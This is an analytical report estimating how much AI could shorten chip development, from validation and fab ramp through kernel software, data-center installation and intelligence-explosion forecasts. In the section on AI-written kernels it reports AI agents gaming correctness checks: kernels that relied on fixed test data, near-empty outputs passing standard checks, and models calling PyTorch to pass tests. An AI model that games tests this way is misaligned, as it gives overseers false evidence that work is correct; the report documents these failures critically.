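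The estimate of 3% to 5% more equipment throughput also comes from McKinsey, which presents it as a typical result of using generative AI on the factory floor. Each wafer can still take just as long to process, as the first section showed, but the extra throughput can shorten the ramp because that stage ends when the fab reaches a target volume. If output would otherwise rise steadily to the target over 24 months, a fab that produces 5% more throughout will get there about a month sooner. This requires the gain to apply to the machines that limit the fab's output.

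McKinsey's other estimates may matter more when something goes wrong. It estimates that AI can reduce machine downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure. AI could also shorten reviews of process changes, which normally take nine to 12 months, by up to 20%, saving about two months each time the ramp is waiting for one.

### Estimated speedups for validation and ramp

The durations in both tables are assumptions chosen to match the constructed path, and the savings are judgments. Validation takes one year, including the wait for the first chips and the expected delay from respins.

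| Work (weeks) | Old | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging the first chips | 18 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Bring-up and writing the production tests | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Qualification | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Expected delay from respins | 16 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 50 | 40 | 26 |
| Stage speedup | 1 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The low case leaves the chance of a respin at 40%. The central case lowers it to 25%, which accounts for more than half of the time saved. If the chance stayed at 40%, the central speedup would fall to about 1.1. The high case lowers the chance to 10% and assumes the foundry gives the first wafers priority. If more than 40% of past projects needed a respin, as survey results suggest, AI has more room to help.

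A new device may need about six more months of tests to establish how it ages. If AI can't shorten these tests and the team has to run them after tape-out, the central speedup falls from 1.3 to about 1.2. The team could avoid this delay by testing the device during process integration.

For the ramp, several kinds of work run in parallel, and the slowest determines when the stage ends.

| Work (months) | Old | Low | Central | High |
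|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield learning | 24 | 22 | 16 | 9 |
| Delivering and installing equipment | 18 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Expanding packaging and memory supply | 18 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Ramp in an existing fab | 24 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Stage speedup | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In the central case, AI makes yield learning 1.5 times as fast, but the ramp then waits for packaging and memory. Even faster yield learning would not shorten the ramp further unless suppliers also expanded sooner. The high case assumes they do, perhaps because the company places orders before the chip passes qualification.

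If the company needs a new fab, construction would take 30 months and the ramp 18, for a total of 48 months, based on the middle of Wei's ranges. In the low case, AI would save one month, a speedup of 1.02. In the central case, construction would take 10% less time and the ramp would be four months shorter, for a total of 41 months and a speedup of 1.2. In the high case, construction would take 24 months and the ramp 10, a speedup of 1.4.

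In the constructed path, which uses an existing fab, the combined time for validation and ramp would fall from three years to 2.8 in the low case, 2.3 in the central case and 1.7 in the high case. If the earlier stages also shorten as estimated and software adoption does not change, the full path would shrink from 15 years to 13.0, 9.9 or 6.1, making it about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.5 times as fast.

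## Software adoption and installation in data centers

Once a fab is producing a chip in volume, programmers still have to finish its software, AI developers have to get their models running on it, and operators have to find power and space for the machines. AI can already write much of the software but helps far less with the rest, so trials and installation will probably eventually take up most of this stage.

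### The software a new chip needs

Besides a compiler, a new chip needs a driver, which lets a computer's operating system send work to the chip. Programmers also write kernels, which are small programs tuned to the chip's memory and processors, because compilers rarely produce the fastest code for the operations that take up most of the running time, such as multiplying matrices. Developers write most models in PyTorch, a framework with hundreds of standard operations called operators. Each operator a model uses needs a kernel for the new chip.

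Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so engineers compare each kernel's output with that of a trusted version, then check that whole models still produce correct outputs. Data centers also need software that divides a model among many chips, moves data between them, and restarts the work when a chip fails.

A single missing kernel can delay a whole model. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes ad-ranking models at Meta that use more than 200 operators just to prepare their input data. If Meta's own AI chip, MTIA, lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta has to delay the model or prepare the data on separate, ordinary servers. In one production system, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with the extra servers and 61 without them. The paper estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one kind of chip. At five weeks each, 200 kernels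 would occupy 20 experts for almost a year.

### Chips whose software came late

AMD launched its MI300X in December 2023, with more memory and a higher advertised speed than Nvidia's H100. A year later, after five months of tests, SemiAnalysis reported that bugs in AMD's public software made it impossible to train models without help from AMD's engineers. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second out of an advertised 1,307 trillion, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion out of 989 trillion. Running trained models was easier, and Microsoft had been renting out MI300X machines since May 2024.

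Intel introduced its Gaudi 2 chip in May 2022 and the next model, Gaudi 3, in April 2024. That October, its chief executive said Intel would miss its $500 million sales target for Gaudi chips that year, partly because the software was hard to use. Intel still had not fixed this problem more than two years after introducing Gaudi 2.

Google's first TPU was running applications in the company's data centers within 22 days of the first tests on silicon, according to its 2016 announcement. Google had a much easier task than a company that sells chips, because it wrote the framework, chose the models and operated the data centers, and so needed software for only a few programs of its own. The historical baseline should therefore be much shorter for companies that make chips for their own use.

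Nvidia's Rubin is a less certain example of software arriving late. In late August 2026, ten months after its tape-out, the only public results came from engineering samples at CoreWeave, a cloud company. Shan and colleagues infer that the software was still immature, though Nvidia may have had commercial reasons to hold results back.

### Kernels written by AI

Several studies have tested whether AI can write kernels. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to cover as much of PyTorch as possible on MTIA. In *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI models received instruction manuals for three unfamiliar chips. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that entered a programming competition for a chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI. In *KForge* (Sereda,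 Bartan and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote kernels for Nvidia and Intel graphics chips.

| Work | Task | Baseline | Correctness check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 568 operators on MTIA | None (speed was not a goal) | PyTorch's own tests, over 20,000 in total | 481 operators passed every test |
| *KernelEvolve* | Meta's production kernels on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips | PyTorch | Comparison with PyTorch's output | 1.25 to 17 times as fast |
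| Nie and colleagues | 23 kinds of AI task on three chips | Each chip's compiler | Comparison with a reference output | Best model solved 56%, 17% and 47% of cases |
| Chun | Three kernels of a 12-billion-parameter model | Competition's official kernels | PyTorch output for three sets of inputs | 9.3 times as fast on average, after 12 days |
| Sereda and colleagues | A whole language model on Nvidia's B200 | Nvidia's tuned software | Automated tests | 2% more throughput |
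| Sereda and colleagues | 37 benchmark tasks on an Intel graphics chip | PyTorch | Automated tests | 5.1 times as fast on average |
| OpenAI | Selected parts of a model on Jalapeño | Kernels by human experts | Not published | 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast |

The gain depends heavily on how good the existing kernels are. Chun estimates that the official kernels took 4.6 to 21 times as long as the chip needs just to read the model's weights from memory. The agents reduced this to at most 1.25 times. On Nvidia's chips, experts have already spent years on the most important kernels. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that transformers spend 80% to 86% of their running time in such kernels, so AI could speed up the whole model by only about 1%. New chips have no comparable library and need the most software, so AI should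 help most with them.

New chips are also the hardest for AI to program, because it was trained on few examples of code for them. Chun cites a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote correct kernels for 92% of tasks in Nvidia's programming language but only 14% in the language of Huawei's Ascend chips. In Nie and colleagues' tests, no model produced a working transformer block, although each had at most 25 attempts. Chun's agents used newer models and prepared by summarizing the chip's manual, measuring its behavior with small test programs, and recording 141 rules about what the compiler would accept. When the organizers changed the compiler partway through, the agents rechecked many of these rules. Chun did not test the agents without this preparation, so it is unclear how much it helped.

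Producing working kernels quickly matters more to the schedule than gaining the last few percent of performance. Using 200 MTIA chips at once, Hammond and colleagues' system finished 95% of a run in two hours and the rest in another six to eight, though the 481 operators it covered in total came from several runs. It also worked on a simulator of a future chip, where a single run covered 73% of the operators. Meta's engineers could therefore find gaps in the compiler and the hardware before tape-out. But when tested on four complete models, the system produced working kernels for only 80% to 87% of the operators they used. People or better AI would have to supply the rest before Meta could run those models entirely on MTIA.

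Checking code is harder to speed up than writing it. Chun's agents proposed kernels that skipped work by relying on specific values in the fixed test data. By Chun's count, six of the ten shortcuts would have failed when the organizers varied the data. Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of all zeros passed the standard check on four of 60 benchmark problems. One of their kernels was scored as 283 times faster because it wrote only 0.3% of the required output.

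Other tests can count a kernel as a success even when it never uses the new chip's programming language. According to *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), one model passed 85% of its tests but used the required language in only 44% of cases, often calling PyTorch instead. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good test scores routinely make real systems slower. Operators therefore need varied test data, trials with live traffic, and a quick way to return to the old kernel. This work usually takes days or weeks, compared with the months experts would need to write everything by hand.

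### Jalapeño and Redwood

OpenAI developed much of Jalapeño's software on engineering samples while still qualifying the chip for production. So far, this work has not delayed deployment. OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues, so engineers can try out kernels without using scarce hardware.

People closely supervised AI's work on the early kernels, but it later wrote efficient ones without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. OpenAI reports that its staff and AI tools got three models outside the original plan running well within two months. If the AI-written parts in the table took up half of a model's running time, they would make the whole model only about a quarter faster. Shan and colleagues also saw the team take eight days to go from splitting a model across eight chips to splitting it across 32.

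Shan and colleagues call the software proven and expect the remaining problems to be mostly in hardware. TechInsights, in *OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency*, considers the software's maturity a weak point, and OpenAI said in August that it was still improving the software. The public tests support a position in between. OpenAI supplied the results, and Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in its laboratory. But those runs used single requests of a standard length, whereas AI agents send long series of requests that put more strain on the software for storing and routing data.

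Architect Labs had AI generate Redwood's drivers, firmware and kernels together with the circuit design. Because the design runs on an FPGA, programmers can test the software on working hardware long before a fab makes the chip. The company says it can regenerate and test the hardware in under 48 hours after a specification change, except for some checks of the whole chip. If the software can be updated as quickly, a late design change would no longer leave programmers months behind.

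Redwood is meant for robots and drones, and in its demonstrations it handles one request at a time. A data-center version would also need software for running thousands of chips together. The comparison with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano is projected from FPGA measurements, as R&D World points out, so it doesn't yet show how well the software would use a manufactured chip.

### Hardware that needs different models

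Developers can move a trained model from one digital chip to another without retraining, even if the new chip's transistors are made from an unusual material. Analog chips, including one made from the imagined memory cells, perform the same multiplications but add errors that vary from chip to chip. Photonic chips, which calculate with light, have a similar problem. Peddie says in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* that customers would have to rewrite their software and check its precision, and that no photonic company has solved this at scale.

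Developers can often restore accuracy by adding artificial errors during training, so that the model learns to tolerate them. This requires the model's weights and suitable training data. A chip company can retrain an open-weight model itself, but it would have to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to adapt a leading closed model for a chip that few data centers own. A cloud company that buys the chips usually cannot retrain a closed model either.

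Short tests on a small model would not be enough to show that the retraining worked. Suppose analog errors give each word the model writes a 0.01% chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake would be 1% in a 100-word answer and 63% in a 10,000-word task, unless the model noticed and corrected it. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño scored as well as Nvidia's chips on a set of grade-school math problems. That is reasonable evidence for a digital chip, but an analog chip would need to be tested on much longer tasks.

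Convincing evidence would come from running the same frontier model on both kinds of hardware, on tasks that take hours, using many chips at different temperatures. The developer would need about 25,000 tasks on each kind of hardware to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 79%, if each kind were tested on a separate sample of tasks. The tests would also have to continue for months if the stored resistances drift.

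A model with a trillion weights would need 100 chips if each could store ten billion, so these tests would have to wait until that many chips were available. Developers could retrain the model earlier on ordinary hardware that simulates the errors, but the simulation would need accurate measurements of how the cells vary. AI could speed up work on the retraining code and the analysis, but it could not shorten a three-month test for drift.

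Spiking chips are much further from running today's models. Their circuits compute only when a signal arrives, which saves energy when most signals are absent, but a transformer would keep most of the circuits active nearly all the time. Peddie writes that no spiking chip runs large language models efficiently. Researchers would have to invent a spiking model that performs as well as a transformer, then train larger and larger versions, since a method that works with a billion weights may fall behind with a trillion. Only a few companies have enough computing power to train the largest versions, and they would have to divert it from their next conventional model. An estimate should treat this work as a research project that may fail, with its own duration and probability of success, not as part of an ordinary software stage.

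### Trials, power and installation

Operators usually start with a small number of machines because they need to know how often the chips fail. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That is one interruption for every 5.8 years of running a single chip.

At that rate, a three-month trial of one of Jalapeño's 128-chip racks would have only five or six interruptions, too few to estimate the rate reliably. A trial of 16 racks would have about 88, enough to estimate it to within roughly 10%. Larger trials can therefore save a lot of time if enough early chips are available. AI cannot make rare faults appear sooner, though it can find the cause of each fault faster once it appears.

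Operators also need enough power. Shan and colleagues report that one rack of Jalapeño chips and its companion rack of ordinary processors together draw about 160 kilowatts, roughly as much as one of Nvidia's recent GB300 racks, but spread over twice the width. A data center built for GB300 racks can probably power and cool Jalapeño too, but many older ones cannot. Getting a new grid connection often takes longer than getting the building or hardware ready, so some operators install gas turbines on site.

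Customers hesitate to order a new chip before its software works, while suppliers want firm orders before they reserve capacity. OpenAI avoids part of this problem because it is the customer for its own chips. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for ten gigawatts of custom chips and said they had signed a term sheet, which sets out a deal's main conditions but usually leaves details open (OpenAI, 2025).

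| Date | Step in the OpenAI–Broadcom plan |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Announcement of the term sheet |
| By the end of 2026 | First deployment, with Microsoft and other partners |
| Until January 2027 | Collection of reliability data with data-center partners |
| Next goal, no public date | 100 megawatts |
| By the end of 2029 | All ten gigawatts |

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. At 160 kilowatts per pair of racks, the 100-megawatt goal would take 625 pairs, or 80,000 chips. Ten gigawatts would take 62,500 pairs, or eight million chips, if later generations used the same power and cooling used none. If OpenAI reached 100 megawatts in mid-2027, it would have to install an average of about 70 pairs a day to reach ten gigawatts by the end of 2029. Writing kernels faster would make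 little difference to that pace.

An estimator also has to define "at scale". A few racks serving customers in December 2026 would count as a deployment but would provide a tiny fraction of the plan's computing power. The 100-megawatt goal is a more useful end point for this stage than either those first racks or the full ten gigawatts, which includes later chips with their own development paths.

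OpenAI is also introducing Cerebras chips gradually. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* describes a plan to add 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in phases through 2028, starting with a single model in production.

### Estimated speedup for the stage

The constructed path allows 18 months for this stage, counting only work that remains after the manufacturing ramp. The division of those months and the time AI could save are estimates based on judgment.

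| Work (months) | Old | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the software and porting models | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Retraining models for analog errors and testing them | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Operator trials | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Installing the first large group of machines | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Stage speedup, analog chip | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Stage speedup, chip that runs today's models | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

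In the low case, AI writes most kernels quickly, but engineers spend months finding the faulty ones. The central case assumes that software work goes three times as fast. This is cautious compared with Chun's 12 days for three kernels, because customers' models need many more. Even if the software took no time, the central-case speedup for an analog chip would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8. The high case requires large early trials, power that is ready when the machines arrive, and an AI developer that starts retraining before the chips are available in volume.

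A company that makes digital chips for its own models may finish its software before the ramp ends, even without AI. It would then have only eight months of trials and installation left. AI would cut that to seven months in the central case, a speedup of 1.1.

The constructed path uses the analog estimates, so this stage takes 1.3 years in the low case, 1.0 in the central case and 0.6 in the high case. Adding the estimates for the other six stages gives a total of 12.8, 9.4 or 5.2 years instead of 15, so the whole path is about 1.2, 1.6 or 2.9 times as fast.

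## Whether slow stages can be overlapped, run in parallel or avoided

The estimates so far add up the stages of a historical path after shortening each one. An optimist about AI could object that the path itself reflects habits from a time when engineers were scarce. A company with almost unlimited AI labor could start later stages early, develop many devices at once, or choose hardware that doesn't need the slowest stages. Robots and bigger budgets might then speed up the remaining physical work.

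### Starting a stage early

Circuit designers can begin before process integration ends if they can predict accurately how the device will behave. They fit a preliminary model to simulations and early test wafers, then design to that model. Intel's designers evidently worked this way on the first RibbonFET processors, which they taped out before the design kit was final.

The table gives a constructed example for the imagined memory cell. In the central estimate, circuit design takes about 11 months, split roughly equally between the new blocks around the cell and ordinary digital logic. The designers start nine months before the final kit arrives, so only two months of layout and checking should remain after that. A respin adds nine months.

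| What happens | Months from final kit to a correct design | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Designers wait for the kit | 11 | 0 |
| They start early, and the prediction is right | 2 | 9 |
| The prediction is wrong, and the kit reveals it | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| The prediction is wrong, and only finished chips reveal it | 11 (including a respin) | 0 |

If the three outcomes of these early starts have odds of 50%, 35% and 15%, the average saving is 5.7 months. If designers catch a wrong prediction in time, they waste work on the new blocks but can still use the digital logic. An error that reaches the finished chips eliminates the saving, and the project has to pay for another set of masks. A second respin would leave the project nine months behind a team that had waited and got its chip right.

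Chip companies overlapped these stages long before AI, so an estimate should credit AI only with the additional overlap. AI can improve the predictions that overlapping depends on, but it may help more by speeding up rework. A team that can redo the new blocks in two months instead of five and a half loses much less time when a prediction is wrong.

Programmers can also start writing software before the chips exist by using an emulator, a machine that imitates the chip's logic. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), a paper on automating chip design, recommends running real workloads on FPGA prototypes to catch faults before tape-out. Emulation works well for digital chips, but an emulator for the imagined memory cell would also need an accurate model of the cell's errors.

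In the central estimate, five months of software work and retraining remain after the manufacturing ramp, and finishing all of it earlier would save those five months. If the real cells made different errors than expected, developers would have to repeat three months of retraining, and the saving would shrink to two months. Operator trials and installation would still need real machines.

Sankaralingam, a researcher at Nvidia, accepts that chips often perform worse than their simulations because of manufacturing variation, heat and errors in power models, and proposes correcting the simulator with measurements from chips already in data centers. No such measurements exist for the first chip built from a new device, so starting later stages early is riskiest for the hardware that takes longest to reach data centers.

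If both early starts went perfectly, they would save 14 months and cut the central path from 9.4 years to 8.2.

### Backing several devices at once

Suppose ten teams each develop a different device, and each device has a 10% chance of reaching production. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 65%.

Backing more devices makes success more likely, but it shortens the wait only if several devices succeed and one of them is quick. The historical devices other than EUV took roughly eight to 16 years of active work. If a single device succeeds and any time in that range is equally likely, it takes 12 years on average. If five succeed, the first takes 9.3 years on average, which is 1.3 times as fast. But if each device has a 10% chance of success, a company would need to back about 50 to expect five successes.

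The ten devices are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. All ten might depend on the same unproven deposition tool, or on materials that fabs refuse to allow in their machines. In the next table, each device still has a 10% chance of success overall, but part of the risk comes from a shared problem that would stop all ten. The last column shows the result if pilot lines have room for only four devices.

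| Chance of a shared problem | At least one success from ten | At least one success from four |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 34% |
| 30% | 55% | 32% |
| 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 19% |

If the devices share most of their risk, developing four is almost as likely to produce a success as developing ten. Testing the shared assumption first would then make more sense, for example by running the questionable material through a fab machine before any team builds a complete device.

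AI could itself create shared risks. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) notes that copies of an AI model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If the same model picks all ten materials, one wrong belief about how thin films grow could make all ten bad choices. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though AI teams are much less varied today.

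Limited space on pilot lines also means that some devices have to wait instead of being developed in parallel. If process integration takes 2.7 years and there is room for four devices at a time, ten devices need three rounds. The chance of at least one success is 34% after 2.7 years and 57% after 5.3 years, and it reaches 65% only after eight years. Teams can speed this up by dropping weak devices after a few learning cycles and giving their places to others.

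Choosing better devices helps more than trying more of them. If AI raised each device's chance of success from 10% to 20%, ten independent devices would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Without that improvement, a company would need about 21 devices to do as well, which would more than double its demand for pilot lines.

### Using processes that fabs already run

In the central case, discovery, device design and process integration take 5.2 of the 9.4 years. A new chip made with an existing manufacturing process avoids all three stages. Sankaralingam argues that this route now offers more than new manufacturing technology does, because AI can search for better chip architectures (the arrangement of a chip's processors, memories and connections).

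In Sankaralingam's main example, computing speed limits how fast a language model reads a prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it writes an answer. Chipmakers nevertheless sold one design for both jobs for years. According to the paper, separate designs could have handled 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work, and chipmakers could have spotted the opportunity much earlier with simple calculations.

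To test whether AI can find such improvements, Sankaralingam had language models extract the design problem from the opening pages of 95 recent papers. Other models then proposed solutions without seeing the published ones. A further model judged 471 of 475 proposals workable, and 232 matched the published mechanism. Elsewhere, the paper gives the success rate as 95%. These results show that AI can produce plausible ideas quickly, but an AI model's judgment is weaker evidence than a detailed simulation or a finished chip.

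Sankaralingam concludes that AI designing chips for a 12-nanometer process, with tape-out cycles of three to four months, can improve designs much faster than people designing for a 3-nanometer process, with cycles of six to nine months. One reason is that moving from 12 to 3 nanometers makes transformers run at most 2.9 times as fast, far less than the eightfold gain that three generations of Moore's law would once have delivered. The other is that a specialized 12-nanometer chip can outperform a general-purpose 7-nanometer chip by a factor of 2.5 on AI models.

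The paper gives no source for these cycle times, and its comparison changes both the process and the use of AI. AI could also design chips for the 3-nanometer process, so only the difference between the processes should count as a benefit of the older one. At the midpoint of each range, a company could complete about seven rounds in two years at 12 nanometers and about three at 3 nanometers. If each round brought the same improvement on either process, each extra round would have to make the chip about a third faster to offset the older process's 2.9-fold disadvantage. That might be possible for the first few rounds, while obvious improvements remain, but it would be hard to sustain.

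Chips can also be specialized on newer processes. OpenAI wanted both fast development and a chip suited to its own models, and it still chose 3 nanometers for Jalapeño. An older process makes more sense for a company that cannot get capacity on the newest one. Sankaralingam notes that several foundries have spare capacity at 12 or 7 nanometers, where their yields are already good. But the proposed chips would still use standard stacked memory and packaging, and in the central estimate those parts, rather than wafers, delay the ramp.

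A better architecture does not speed up the development of a new device. Sankaralingam's system searches for designs within ordinary digital silicon, and Sankaralingam accepts that quantum or brain-inspired computing may need physical insights that such a search cannot supply. Better architectures for chips made on older processes could even delay new devices by reducing the need for them, much as improvements in flat transistors postponed the FinFET.

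The imagined memory cell occupies a middle position, because it may need only a few added steps.

### Forethought's time lags

Some forecasts of AI progress assume much shorter delays than the historical record suggests. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an analysis from the research organization Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips and manufacturing methods. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

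The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months needed to train a new model. For chip technology, the analysis assumes that integrating new technology into fabs takes months and making a useful stock of chips takes many months. For chip production, it assumes that building new fabs takes years. The table matches these delays to particular technologies and includes a longer delay from Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

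| Estimated delay | Technology it fits | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to start making a new design | A finished design on an existing process | Jalapeño's first chips arrived about six months after tape-out |
| Months to integrate new technology | A changed step in a familiar process | Fabs normally take nine to 12 months to review a process change |
| Many months to make a stock of chips | A chip already in production | OpenAI plans about a year between Jalapeño's first deployment and most of its output |
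| Years to build fabs | More capacity for an existing process | TSMC takes two to three years to build a fab, and one or two more to reach mass production |
| "Sometimes very long" for basic materials science | A device that needs a new process | Intel took four years from complete high-k transistors to volume production, and seven to eight years for RibbonFET |
| Decades, according to Ord | A successor to EUV lithography | EUV took 33 years from first images to volume production |

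"Months" is therefore reasonable for a new chip or a modest change to a process, but far too short for a device that needs a new process. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill anticipate part of this criticism. They argue that the slowest parts need not hold back the whole loop, because AI will speed up the quick parts first and later shorten the slow ones. They also think that chip design and better lithography machines contribute more to progress than basic materials research. These are good reasons not to let one slow device determine a forecast of overall AI progress, but they don't help to forecast when that device will arrive.

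The analysis gives about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating, if regulation and other human obstacles do not interfere. Progress counts as accelerating if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling only the mental work would produce fewer, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits, but the team thinks the number would probably stay above one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains the odds but describes its explanations as qualitative only.

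The 65% is therefore a rough judgment about whether progress would keep speeding up, and is little help in estimating how long any one device would take. The chip industry brought out improved processes every few years, even though each device took a decade or more to develop, because it worked on several at once. In fab terms, it had high throughput despite long elapsed times.

Ord defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time one cycle takes, and thinks every loop probably has a minimum. In an illustration based on a 1985 model, computing speed doubles in two years. AI researchers running on the faster machines then need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. Mathematically, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than six months, growth instead settles at two doublings a year, which is still extremely fast.

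Minimum times matter even more for new devices, because a device adds no computing power until it reaches data centers. If the first device takes eight years and each device makes AI researchers twice as fast, the second might take four years. The third might take two, or three if wafer runs and tests need at least three years. The first device would take the full eight years unless AI improved in the meantime for other reasons.

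### Dividing the work among many AIs

Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, questions how much faster research can go even when AI does all of it. A factory can double its output by doubling its workers and machines, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce only one useful result. Extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into different tasks, done at the same time, and the results combined.

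Trammell imagines a factory trying to make robots more efficiently. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, so Trammell counts it as "parallelization technology", along with systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. Research can use only as much labor as this technology allows.

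Progress then depends on how quickly the technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past and says hardly anyone has studied how the balance will change. One proposed experiment would give progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measure how much faster they solve it.

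Process integration, for example, is hard to divide. Suppose it takes 12 learning cycles that each fix one fault, then four more to confirm the finished process. Eight faults are visible from the start, and the other four form a chain in which each appears only after engineers have fixed the one before. With enough wafers and AI labor, engineers could fix the eight visible faults in one cycle, provided the corrections do not interfere with one another. The chain would still take four cycles and confirmation another four, so the stage would take nine cycles instead of 16, making it 1.8 times as fast. Adding more AI engineers would not shorten it further unless they could predict the hidden faults.

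Trammell also argues that the limits may be looser for AI than for people, because AI researchers can share code and results without years of training, and can become more capable as well as more numerous. An earlier growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It includes feedback between fields of research and the extra research that a richer economy can fund. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

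The two arguments differ mainly over whether automation can keep removing the slow steps. It may do so in software research, where AI can run many small experiments and improve its own tools. In process integration, the optimistic model would hold only if AI made most test wafers unnecessary, and there is little evidence yet that it can do this for unfamiliar materials.

### Robots and higher spending

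In the essay *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States gives a low estimate of what robots would add. The engineer estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and also controlled humanoid robots, production of advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. At those rates, output would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3, so this part of the path would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

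The essay gives two main reasons. Advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mostly maintain and repair the machines. Equipment is also slow to make. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation in a fab. The engineer has first-hand experience of the work but says the growth estimate is ultimately a guess.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give a much higher estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They consider robots that build more robots, along with the factories and parts they need. With plenty of AI labor but today's physical technology, they think the number of robots might double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. A later Forethought interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year for a self-replicating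 economy in which labor is free.

The estimates differ partly because they describe different periods. The Samsung engineer assumes today's equipment suppliers and looks a few years ahead, while Davidson and Hadshar describe an economy in which robots can also increase the suppliers' capacity. They expect physical growth to start later than the growth in AI's mental abilities and to be slower at first. For a device now entering development, the lower estimate is the safer guide to the next few years. The higher estimate could matter by the time the device reaches its manufacturing ramp, especially if it needs a new fab.

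Even doubling the number of robots every year would mainly raise throughput. More robots could build ten fabs at once, but they could not finish each one ten times sooner, because crews cannot install machines until the building is ready, and concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength. Robots might save more time in research laboratories, where people still load many tools by hand.

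Higher spending can help sooner than robots can, by funding more pilot lines, priority for test wafers, and equipment ordered before the chip passes qualification. In the central estimate, process integration needs 12 learning cycles of 11.5 weeks each. Paying for priority might cut fabrication from ten weeks per cycle to seven, which would shorten the stage by eight months, from 138 weeks to 102.

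A company with an almost unlimited budget could cut 12 cycles from 2.7 years to about seven months if every lot took the 15 days that Rapidus promises for urgent ones, plus three days for analysis. It would need a fast line that accepted the new material and treated every test lot as urgent. The Samsung engineer estimates that an advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, so building one for a single device would take at least as long as the roughly two years it saved. The plan makes sense only if such a line already exists or will serve many devices.

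Even on that line, engineers would need the result of one cycle before planning the next. A 1,000-hour stress test would still take six weeks. If a three-month test showed that the stored resistances were drifting, the corrected cells would need another three months of testing, regardless of the budget.

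## Worked estimates for three kinds of new hardware

This section applies the estimates for single stages to three complete paths, which are illustrative and have constructed durations. Path A, a new chip on an existing process, takes 36 months without AI. Path B, a device that an existing fab can make with a few added steps, takes eight years from a working laboratory demonstration. Path C is the 15-year path for a device that needs a new process.

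| Stage | A (years) | B (years) | C (years) | Speedup, low | Speedup, central | Speedup, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | – | – | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Device design | – | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Process integration | – | 2.5 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Circuit design | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
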